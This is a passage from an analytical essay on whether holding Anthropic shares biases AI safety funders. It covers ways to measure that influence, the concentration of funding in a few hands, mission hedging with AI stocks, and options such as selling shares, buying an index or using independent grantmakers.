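To separate the effect of shares from existing differences between funders who own them and funders who don't, researchers could use a difference-in-differences estimate. They would measure the change in the percentage of shareholders' AI grants that goes to work for a pause or ban as their stakes grow, then subtract the change in the same percentage for funders without shares over the same period. The result is the estimated effect of the shares.

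Suppose that between 2024 and 2026 shareholders raised the percentage from 4 to 5, while other funders raised it from 10 to 20. The shareholders' lower starting percentage could be due to selection. But their increase was also 9 points smaller, although both groups saw the same alarming news, and that would be good evidence that the shares held them back. If both groups had raised the percentage by 10 points, the shares would probably have made no difference. Using percentages instead of dollars avoids mistaking a larger budget for a change in priorities.

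The calculation assumes that both groups would have changed equally without the shares, and there are very few funders to compare. A single year's figures can also be misleading. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that Redwood Research's revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, before Coefficient's grantmakers recommended more than $70 million for it in 2026. A researcher would need several years of grants from each group, and preferably a list of the applications each funder turned down, because without that list nobody can tell whether a funder avoids pause campaigns or receives few good proposals from them.

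Moskovitz's known giving doesn't suggest that he has become more protective of Anthropic. By early 2025 Good Ventures had stopped funding several kinds of work, including that of MIRI and the online forum LessWrong. In 2026, with the Anthropic shares worth many times more, he gave $29 million through the Survival and Flourishing Fund and promised about $5 million to Lightcone Commons, which the head of LessWrong launched. If the shares were pulling him away from Anthropic's harshest critics, we would expect him to fund them less as the shares rose in value. But these sums are small compared with Coefficient's budget, and one person's change of direction could have many causes.

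When the lockups end in 2027, some funders will sell their shares and others won't, which will allow a further test. If the sellers then start paying for pause campaigns and the others don't, the shares were probably influencing the sellers' grants. But some may sell because they have already lost faith in Anthropic, which could also explain the change in their grants. The test would be more informative if some funders committed now to selling on fixed dates, whatever they came to think of the company, and published their grants before and after each sale.

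## Whether a stake in one lab ties a funder to that lab's strategy

Funders who keep their Anthropic shares after the lockups end will have a financial stake in the success of one company, which has its own view of how to make AI safe. Some critics worry that this stake will lead them to adopt that view and neglect others, including the view that no company should build much more capable AI.

### Anthropic's strategy

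Anthropic builds some of the world's most capable models, uses them for safety research, and tries to show other companies that a careful lab can succeed. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argues that safety researchers need such models because some dangers may appear only in models close to human ability, and some safety methods work only on large models. It adds that if advanced AI turns out to be very dangerous, convincing evidence of that will also have to come from large models. Anthropic acknowledged that this research could speed the release of dangerous technology.

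Amodei calls setting an example a "Race to the Top" and describes how it works in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). When new employees say they chose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few have done so, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He thinks this works best when Anthropic is the leading lab, but admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

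Anthropic's strategy is convenient for shareholders to believe in, because a commercial lead gives the company more influence over its rivals and also makes its shares more valuable. Safety research can also be profitable, and Anthropic says it does this work inside the company because the research has "for-profit value" as well as a public benefit. A funder who prefers an international ban has no such reason to want Anthropic to lead.

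Critics dispute several of the beliefs behind the strategy. One objects to its assumptions that researchers with enough talent and money can make superintelligence safe within a few years, and that building more capable models helps them do it. The same critic thinks the strategy wrongly ranks technical research above treaties, strict laws and public campaigns against the AI industry. If these assumptions are wrong, more money for research could even do harm by reassuring politicians who would otherwise have acted. Mowshowitz takes a milder view. He thinks Anthropic is a great company if its methods can solve the problem, but that things look grim for everyone if they can't.

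Anthropic's strategy does allow for stopping. In 2023 the company wrote that if AI safety proved nearly unsolvable, it might put its efforts into safety research and "halting AI progress in the meantime". Amodei still says the company would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely, but he doesn't believe that now. In his September essay, he wrote that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. A funder who followed Anthropic's thinking would therefore have rejected a slowdown in 2023 and supported one in 2026, and would never have paid for a pause campaign.

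### How one company's view could spread

Anthropic's view can become the whole field's view without anyone ordering it. People worried about AI helped found the company, joined it or invested in it. Its success made them rich, and they are now becoming some of the largest donors to AI safety. They will probably take advice from people they already know, many of whom work at Anthropic or at groups that cooperate with it. Organisations that want grants can guess what these donors like and propose it. The groups that win grants then train the field's next experts, whose advice later donors will follow.

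The advice matters because so few people give it. Julian Hazell of Coefficient Giving estimated that only 30 to 60 people in the world seriously evaluate AI safety grants. In early 2025, Benjamin Todd of the careers charity 80,000 Hours estimated that Good Ventures provided more than half of all philanthropic funding for AI safety and about 80 percent of many groups' budgets.

Mistakes in this field are also hard to detect, because nobody can count the catastrophes a grant has prevented. Donors have to rely on experts to judge which research is promising, and if both share a mistaken belief, it can go uncorrected for years.

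Anthropic's success can spread its strategy even if owning shares changes nobody's mind. Imagine ten donors with $1 billion each. Five believe in Anthropic's strategy and have all their money in its shares, and the other five want a ban and hold cash. If the shares rise fifteenfold, as they have since March 2025, the believers will hold 94 percent of the money, up from 50 percent. Selling the shares would not reverse this, since the believers would still have $75 billion.

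An obvious defence of the shareholders is that they believed in the strategy before they were rich. Anthropic published its reasoning in March 2023, and its founders had been studying the risks for years. This is good evidence that the money didn't create the belief, but it doesn't show that the founders would give up the belief as readily as other people would if the evidence turned against it. Supporters of a ban have lost influence whether or not the money created the belief.

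### Do Anthropic's shareholders agree with Anthropic?

The argument is weaker if shareholders disagree with each other. Anthropic has thousands of employees, and Nolan describes them as a mixture of true believers, people hoping to profit from the listing, and effective altruists, who try to find out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Several Anthropic employees signed the 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence. Many employees also care about other causes, and Pollard reports that charities working on global health and animal welfare are hoping for donations from Anthropic's staff.

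However, the donors don't have to be unanimous to change the field. If 80 percent of the new money supported Anthropic's approach and 20 percent supported its opponents, most new jobs and research groups would still depend on donors who agreed with Anthropic.

Tallinn is the clearest exception among the early investors. He signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause, which Amodei thinks would have been pointless. Moskovitz donated to OpenAI early on and then fell out with its leaders as it became more of a business, according to the New York Times article reposted by Matrice Jacobine. His recent call for the labs to slow down would be stronger evidence of independence if Amodei hadn't asked for the same thing two months earlier. Shareholders show their independence more clearly when they support a measure that Anthropic opposes.

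One critic who made the case against relying on Anthropic's money in 2026, before the listing, offered three predictions for the next five years:

- Money from Anthropic shares will make up more than 40 percent of funding for AI safety nonprofits.
- Groups that recommend binding limits on the development of the most capable models will grow more slowly than the rest of the field.
- METR's budget will grow more slowly than those of evaluators closer to Anthropic, unless it finds substantial money from governments or from donors outside the industry.

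The critic would admit to being wrong if more than half of the funding came from outside the industry and the groups' findings led to binding limits on Anthropic.

The 40 percent figure measures Anthropic's success more than its influence on anyone's judgement. If the co-founders gave 1 percent of their pledged $112 billion to AI safety each year, that would roughly match what Coefficient expects to commit in 2026. The prediction about binding limits is more relevant, but Anthropic's position has since changed. Amodei now proposes a law with compulsory testing, embedded evaluators and speed limits on AI that improves itself, so a group could recommend binding limits and still be taking a position Anthropic favours. Tracking groups that recommend limits Anthropic opposes, such as a pause, would be more informative. METR is only one organisation, and its budget could rise or fall for many reasons.

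Other sources of money could weaken Anthropic's influence. Governments pay for safety institutes, and foundations such as Hewlett, MacArthur and Sloan have begun to fund work on AI. But these sources would have to grow very quickly to keep up with giving from AI wealth. Pollard cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff, of the payments company Stripe, that the rising value of leading US AI firms could add at least $37 billion a year in intended giving to all causes.

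### What shareholders say about themselves

Some people who hold or could receive lab equity have discussed the conflict publicly. Before Holden Karnofsky joined Anthropic, when he was considering work on AI safety standards, someone asked how he would handle his wife's shares in Anthropic and OpenAI. He replied that her pledge to give away 80 percent covered only her Anthropic equity and wasn't legally binding. He said he regularly opened meetings by mentioning the conflict. He also thought it might limit him to giving advice or keep him out of the work altogether.

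Karnofsky pointed out that anyone writing standards for AI labs would want to hear from the labs' employees, whose conflict of interest is even more direct than a shareholder's. This is a fair argument for listening to shareholders but not for letting them make the final decision, a distinction Karnofsky made himself.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who spent about seven years at Open Philanthropy, joined Anthropic in late 2025 to help design Claude's character, and expected to receive shares in the company. In the essay announcing his move, he put the chance that advanced AI destroys humanity's future in double digits and said that neither Anthropic nor anyone else had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely.

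A reader asked Carlsmith why he was comfortable with that, arguing that someone whose work might show that a model is too dangerous to release should first make sure they won't lose a fortune by saying so. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real and that refusing the shares would remove much of it, but he said the sum was too large to turn down casually. He wanted to be able to donate, fund his own projects, help his family and perhaps raise children. He decided to accept the shares for now, arrange his finances so that he could afford to leave or see the shares fall, and reconsider later.

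His essay is decent evidence that the prospect of shares doesn't stop people from criticising labs, but he had formed and published many of those opinions before he joined. A similar essay written after several years at the company would be better evidence of how owning shares affects someone's judgement.

Another Anthropic employee considered refusing shares or irrevocably promising all of them to charity, mainly so that outsiders could see that at least one person at the company was free of this bias. The employee instead made a legally binding pledge to donate half, the most that Anthropic would match. The employee hardly ever thought about the shares when arguing inside the company for something that would cost it money. Friends, colleagues and a prestigious job seemed to the employee to be much stronger sources of bias.

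Someone replied that people don't notice everything that influences them, and the employee accepted that outsiders had reason to be sceptical. The experiments on auditors and advisers support that reply, since they show that people can be biased while sincerely trying to be accurate. We can learn from self-reports which reasons people are aware of and what precautions they have taken, but not how the same people would judge a pause if they owned no shares.

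The employee also argued that giving up one person's shares would barely reduce the conflict. Anthropic's staff tend to support similar causes, so an employee who cares about those causes wants the company to do well even if they own no shares. The same could be true of a foundation. Suppose it has $1 billion in Anthropic shares, and other shareholders plan to give the same causes $20 billion. A pause that halved the share price would cost those causes $10.5 billion. If the foundation sold its shares first, it would avoid only $500 million of that loss, or about 5 percent.

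This argument is a serious problem for anyone who hopes that selling will make a funder neutral. But it assumes that people care as much about money other donors will spend as about money they control, and most people probably don't. A foundation's staff can lose their jobs when its own endowment shrinks, and its founder may take pride in what it achieves.

### Holding AI shares as a hedge

Mission hedging offers a reason to keep the shares despite these conflicts. The economist Brigitte Roth Tran developed the idea for foundation endowments. A foundation that fights climate change could buy shares in oil companies. If the world burns more oil than expected, the shares may rise, and the foundation will have more money when it needs more. If the world burns less, the foundation will have less money but will also need less.

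Suppose AI is equally likely to advance quickly or slowly, and a dollar of safety work does three times as much good if it advances quickly. A foundation can hold $1 billion in cash or put it into AI shares, which will be worth $1.5 billion if AI advances quickly and $500 million if it advances slowly. The foundation will do 25 percent more good on average by holding the shares, even though their average return is no higher than that of cash.

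The benefit shrinks if the shares don't follow AI progress closely. A correlation measures how closely they follow it, and is 1 if the two always move together and 0 if they are unrelated. With a correlation of 0.3 in this example, the shares would move in the right direction 65 percent of the time, and the foundation would do only 7.5 percent more good than with cash.

Michael Dickens, who studies how charitable donors should invest, concluded in *Philanthropists Probably Shouldn't Mission-Hedge AI Progress* that 0.3 was the best a simple portfolio of AI shares could achieve. He had to estimate this indirectly, because his data ended in 2022 and few companies did nothing but AI. Across all US industries, he found an average correlation of 0.21 between an industry's revenue and its share prices. After he subtracted the movements of the whole market, it fell to 0.04. He also compared chipmakers'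 shares with three measures of AI progress:

| Measure of AI progress | Correlation with chipmakers' shares | Correlation with the S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on AI benchmarks | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Computing power used to train models | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Size of models | 0.52 | 0.50 |

On two of the three measures, an index of 500 large American companies was about as good a hedge as the chipmakers, so a foundation could have got most of the benefit without investing specifically in AI companies.

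Dickens compared mission hedging with a diversified portfolio bought partly with borrowed money. He found that the diversified portfolio usually did more good, because its extra return outweighed the value of having more money when AI advanced quickly. He assumed that AI shares would return 7 percent a year with a volatility, or typical yearly swing, of 25 percent, and that a portfolio of the whole world's investments would return 5 percent with a volatility of 9 percent. By borrowing at 2 percent to buy more of the global portfolio until it was as risky as the AI shares, an investor could earn about 10 percent a year.

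Parts of this result may be out of date. Interest rates have risen since 2022, and borrowing at 5 percent to buy investments that return 5 percent gains nothing. Dickens also found that mission hedging looks better when the shares are very volatile and strongly correlated with AI progress. Anthropic's shares are volatile, and because it is a large listed company that does almost nothing but AI, they may follow AI progress more closely than anything he could test.

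Anthropic shares are a poor hedge against AI progress in general, because much of their price depends on how Anthropic performs against its rivals. If OpenAI made a dangerous breakthrough and took most of Anthropic's customers, AI would be advancing quickly while Anthropic's shareholders lost money. Owning shares in several labs would protect a funder against that loss.

*Does EA's funding base have the wrong correlation structure?* argues that AI shares could crash just when AI is going badly and safety work urgently needs money. The post also considers the objection that a crash would more likely mean AI had turned out to be less powerful than expected. Either kind of crash is possible, and a funder can't know in advance which to prepare for. Even if the shares soar as the danger grows, the money is useless unless the funder can sell them and pay researchers before it is too late.

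Quick progress might also make money less useful. If researchers can't finish in time, extra funding achieves little, so a funder should want more money in the slow scenario. When Dickens tried a model in which savings grow until transformative AI arrives, he found no plausible numbers that favoured mission hedging. The case for hedging depends heavily on assumptions about how useful money would be, and Dickens said he had largely made his up. He was also unsure which model was right.

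### Too much money in the same shares

Even a funder who wants to bet on AI has a reason to avoid investing in Anthropic, because so many other safety donors already own shares in it. Those donors will be rich if Anthropic beats its rivals and much poorer if it doesn't, and an extra dollar will probably do more good when they have less.

Suppose these donors will have $150 billion if Anthropic wins and $50 billion if it falls behind, with equal chances, and that an extra dollar does three times as much good in the poorer case. A new donor could put $1 million into Anthropic shares, which would be worth $1.5 million if it wins and $500,000 if it falls behind. Keeping the $1 million in cash would do a third more good on average than buying those shares. Buying shares in a rival with the reverse payoffs would do two-thirds more good than buying Anthropic shares, but would give the donor a reason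 to favour that rival.

Anthropic's success might also make outside money less useful if Anthropic does the most obvious safety research itself, leaving outside donors with harder or less promising projects. On the other hand, a leading lab that cares about safety might give outside researchers better access to its models, helping them achieve more with each dollar. It is hard to say which effect is larger, so the better reason to sell is that many donors own the same shares.

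The collapse of FTX in 2022 showed what can happen when a field depends on one source of wealth. The cryptocurrency exchange had made its founders rich, and their Future Fund gave generously to AI safety. People left their jobs to start new organisations. Within months, the money disappeared and more groups were competing for the funding that remained. Anthropic is a real business with enormous sales and isn't comparable to FTX in other respects. But Canelakes points out that the size of its giving depends on its share price, and groups that hire staff based on that price could face a similar shock.

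### One lab, several labs or an index

How much selling would reduce a funder's conflicts depends on what the funder buys instead. Suppose a foundation has $5 billion to invest and three events could affect it. In the first column, a research group it funds reveals a safety failure at one lab, and a tenth of that lab's value shifts to its rivals as customers leave. As in the earlier model of a lab's value, the testing rule lowers the industry's value by 10 percent but raises this lab's shares by 5 percent, and the pause lowers every lab's value by 40 percent. The index has a fifth of its money in AI labs and their suppliers, which lose as much as the industry does, and the rest is unaffected.

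| $5 billion held in | Report on one lab | Testing rule | Pause by all labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| That lab | −$500 million | +$250 million | −$2 billion |
| Every lab, in proportion to its value | 0 | −$500 million | −$2 billion |
| A broad index | 0 | −$100 million | −$400 million |
| Cash | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A foundation that owns shares in every lab has no financial reason to protect one lab from criticism. But it loses just as much in a pause as it would if it held shares in only one lab, and it gains a reason to oppose the testing rule. This portfolio would also be hard to buy now, because OpenAI isn't listed.

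Holding the index removes any reason to favour one lab and avoids most of the loss from a pause. If a $10 million campaign would make a pause one percentage point more likely, the expected loss on the foundation's investments would be $20 million with one lab's shares and $4 million with the index. The campaign would still cost the foundation more than if it held cash, but the difference is probably too small to change its decision. A foundation that wants to reduce the loss further could choose a fund without technology companies.

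Some donors think that holding an index to stay impartial would mean giving up too much money. Suppose AI companies make up 5 percent of an index and grow until they make up half of it, while the other companies keep their value. The AI companies' shares would have grown 19-fold and the index only 1.9-fold, so a funder who had chosen the index would have a tenth as much money as one who had held only the AI companies' shares.

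A funder loses less by holding the index instead of AI shares if much of the growth has already happened. If AI companies start at 30 percent of the index and grow to half, their shares rise 2.3-fold and the index 1.4-fold. The funder with the index then ends up with 40 percent less money than one with AI shares, rather than 90 percent less. Today's share prices also already reflect the hope that AI could become enormously valuable, so a funder who expects AI shares to do far better than the index has to believe that other investors are still underestimating them. Some of the largest gains might also come too late to spend on safety.

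Selling has other drawbacks. A shareholder may be able to sit in on board meetings, as Tallinn does as an observer. An employee who owns shares can tell colleagues that a safety measure is worth it even though it will cost them all money, which may be more persuasive than the same argument from someone who owns no shares. If the co-founders sold most of their shares quickly, other investors might lose confidence in the company. These are reasons for insiders to sell gradually, but they hardly apply to a foundation whose main work is making grants.

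Past behaviour suggests that many employees won't diversify on their own. In February 2026 Anthropic let current and former staff sell up to $6 billion of shares, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*. The employee who pledged half of their shares has helped colleagues plan their donations, and believes that many people with earlier chances to sell used the proceeds to exercise options on more Anthropic stock. They did this largely for tax reasons, and it could greatly increase their later donations if the price rose, but it also made them more dependent on one company.

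### Separating donors from grantmakers

To keep the shares from influencing the grants, a funder who can't or won't sell them could give the money to independent grantmakers and have no say in who receives it. Ideally, the grantmakers wouldn't know what the funder owned.

The best-known donors can no longer keep their holdings secret. Every grantmaker in AI safety knows that Anthropic's founders own Anthropic shares, and can look up the price. If the grantmakers' budget for next year depends on that price, they have a stake in the company even if the donor never speaks to them. Independent grantmakers are also likely to be the donor's friends or former colleagues when only a few dozen people do this work.

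A firewall would work better if the donor first sold enough shares to cover several years of grants. The grantmakers would then have a fixed sum to spend, and a fall in Anthropic's share price wouldn't affect their budget until that money ran out. They could give research groups the same security through multi-year grants that the donor couldn't cancel. A group with three years of money in the bank can publish a damaging report on Anthropic without worrying about next month's salaries, although this protection may weaken in the third year.

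Groups can also protect themselves by limiting how much they take from people with a stake in AI labs. A group with a $10 million budget and a 25 percent limit would lose at most $2.5 million if those donors left. Such a limit is most valuable for groups that evaluate labs or advise governments on regulating them. But it could force a group to shrink if it can't raise the other $7.5 million elsewhere.

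Donors without lab shares could make that less likely by paying for the work that shareholders avoid. Coefficient has estimated that the opportunities it recommends to outside donors are typically two to five times as cost-effective as the last dollar Good Ventures spends on AI safety, because they include projects Good Ventures is badly placed to fund. If that is right, a donor with $10 million in cash could do as much good as Good Ventures would with another $20 million to $50 million, and would not risk the value of any shares by supporting Anthropic's critics.
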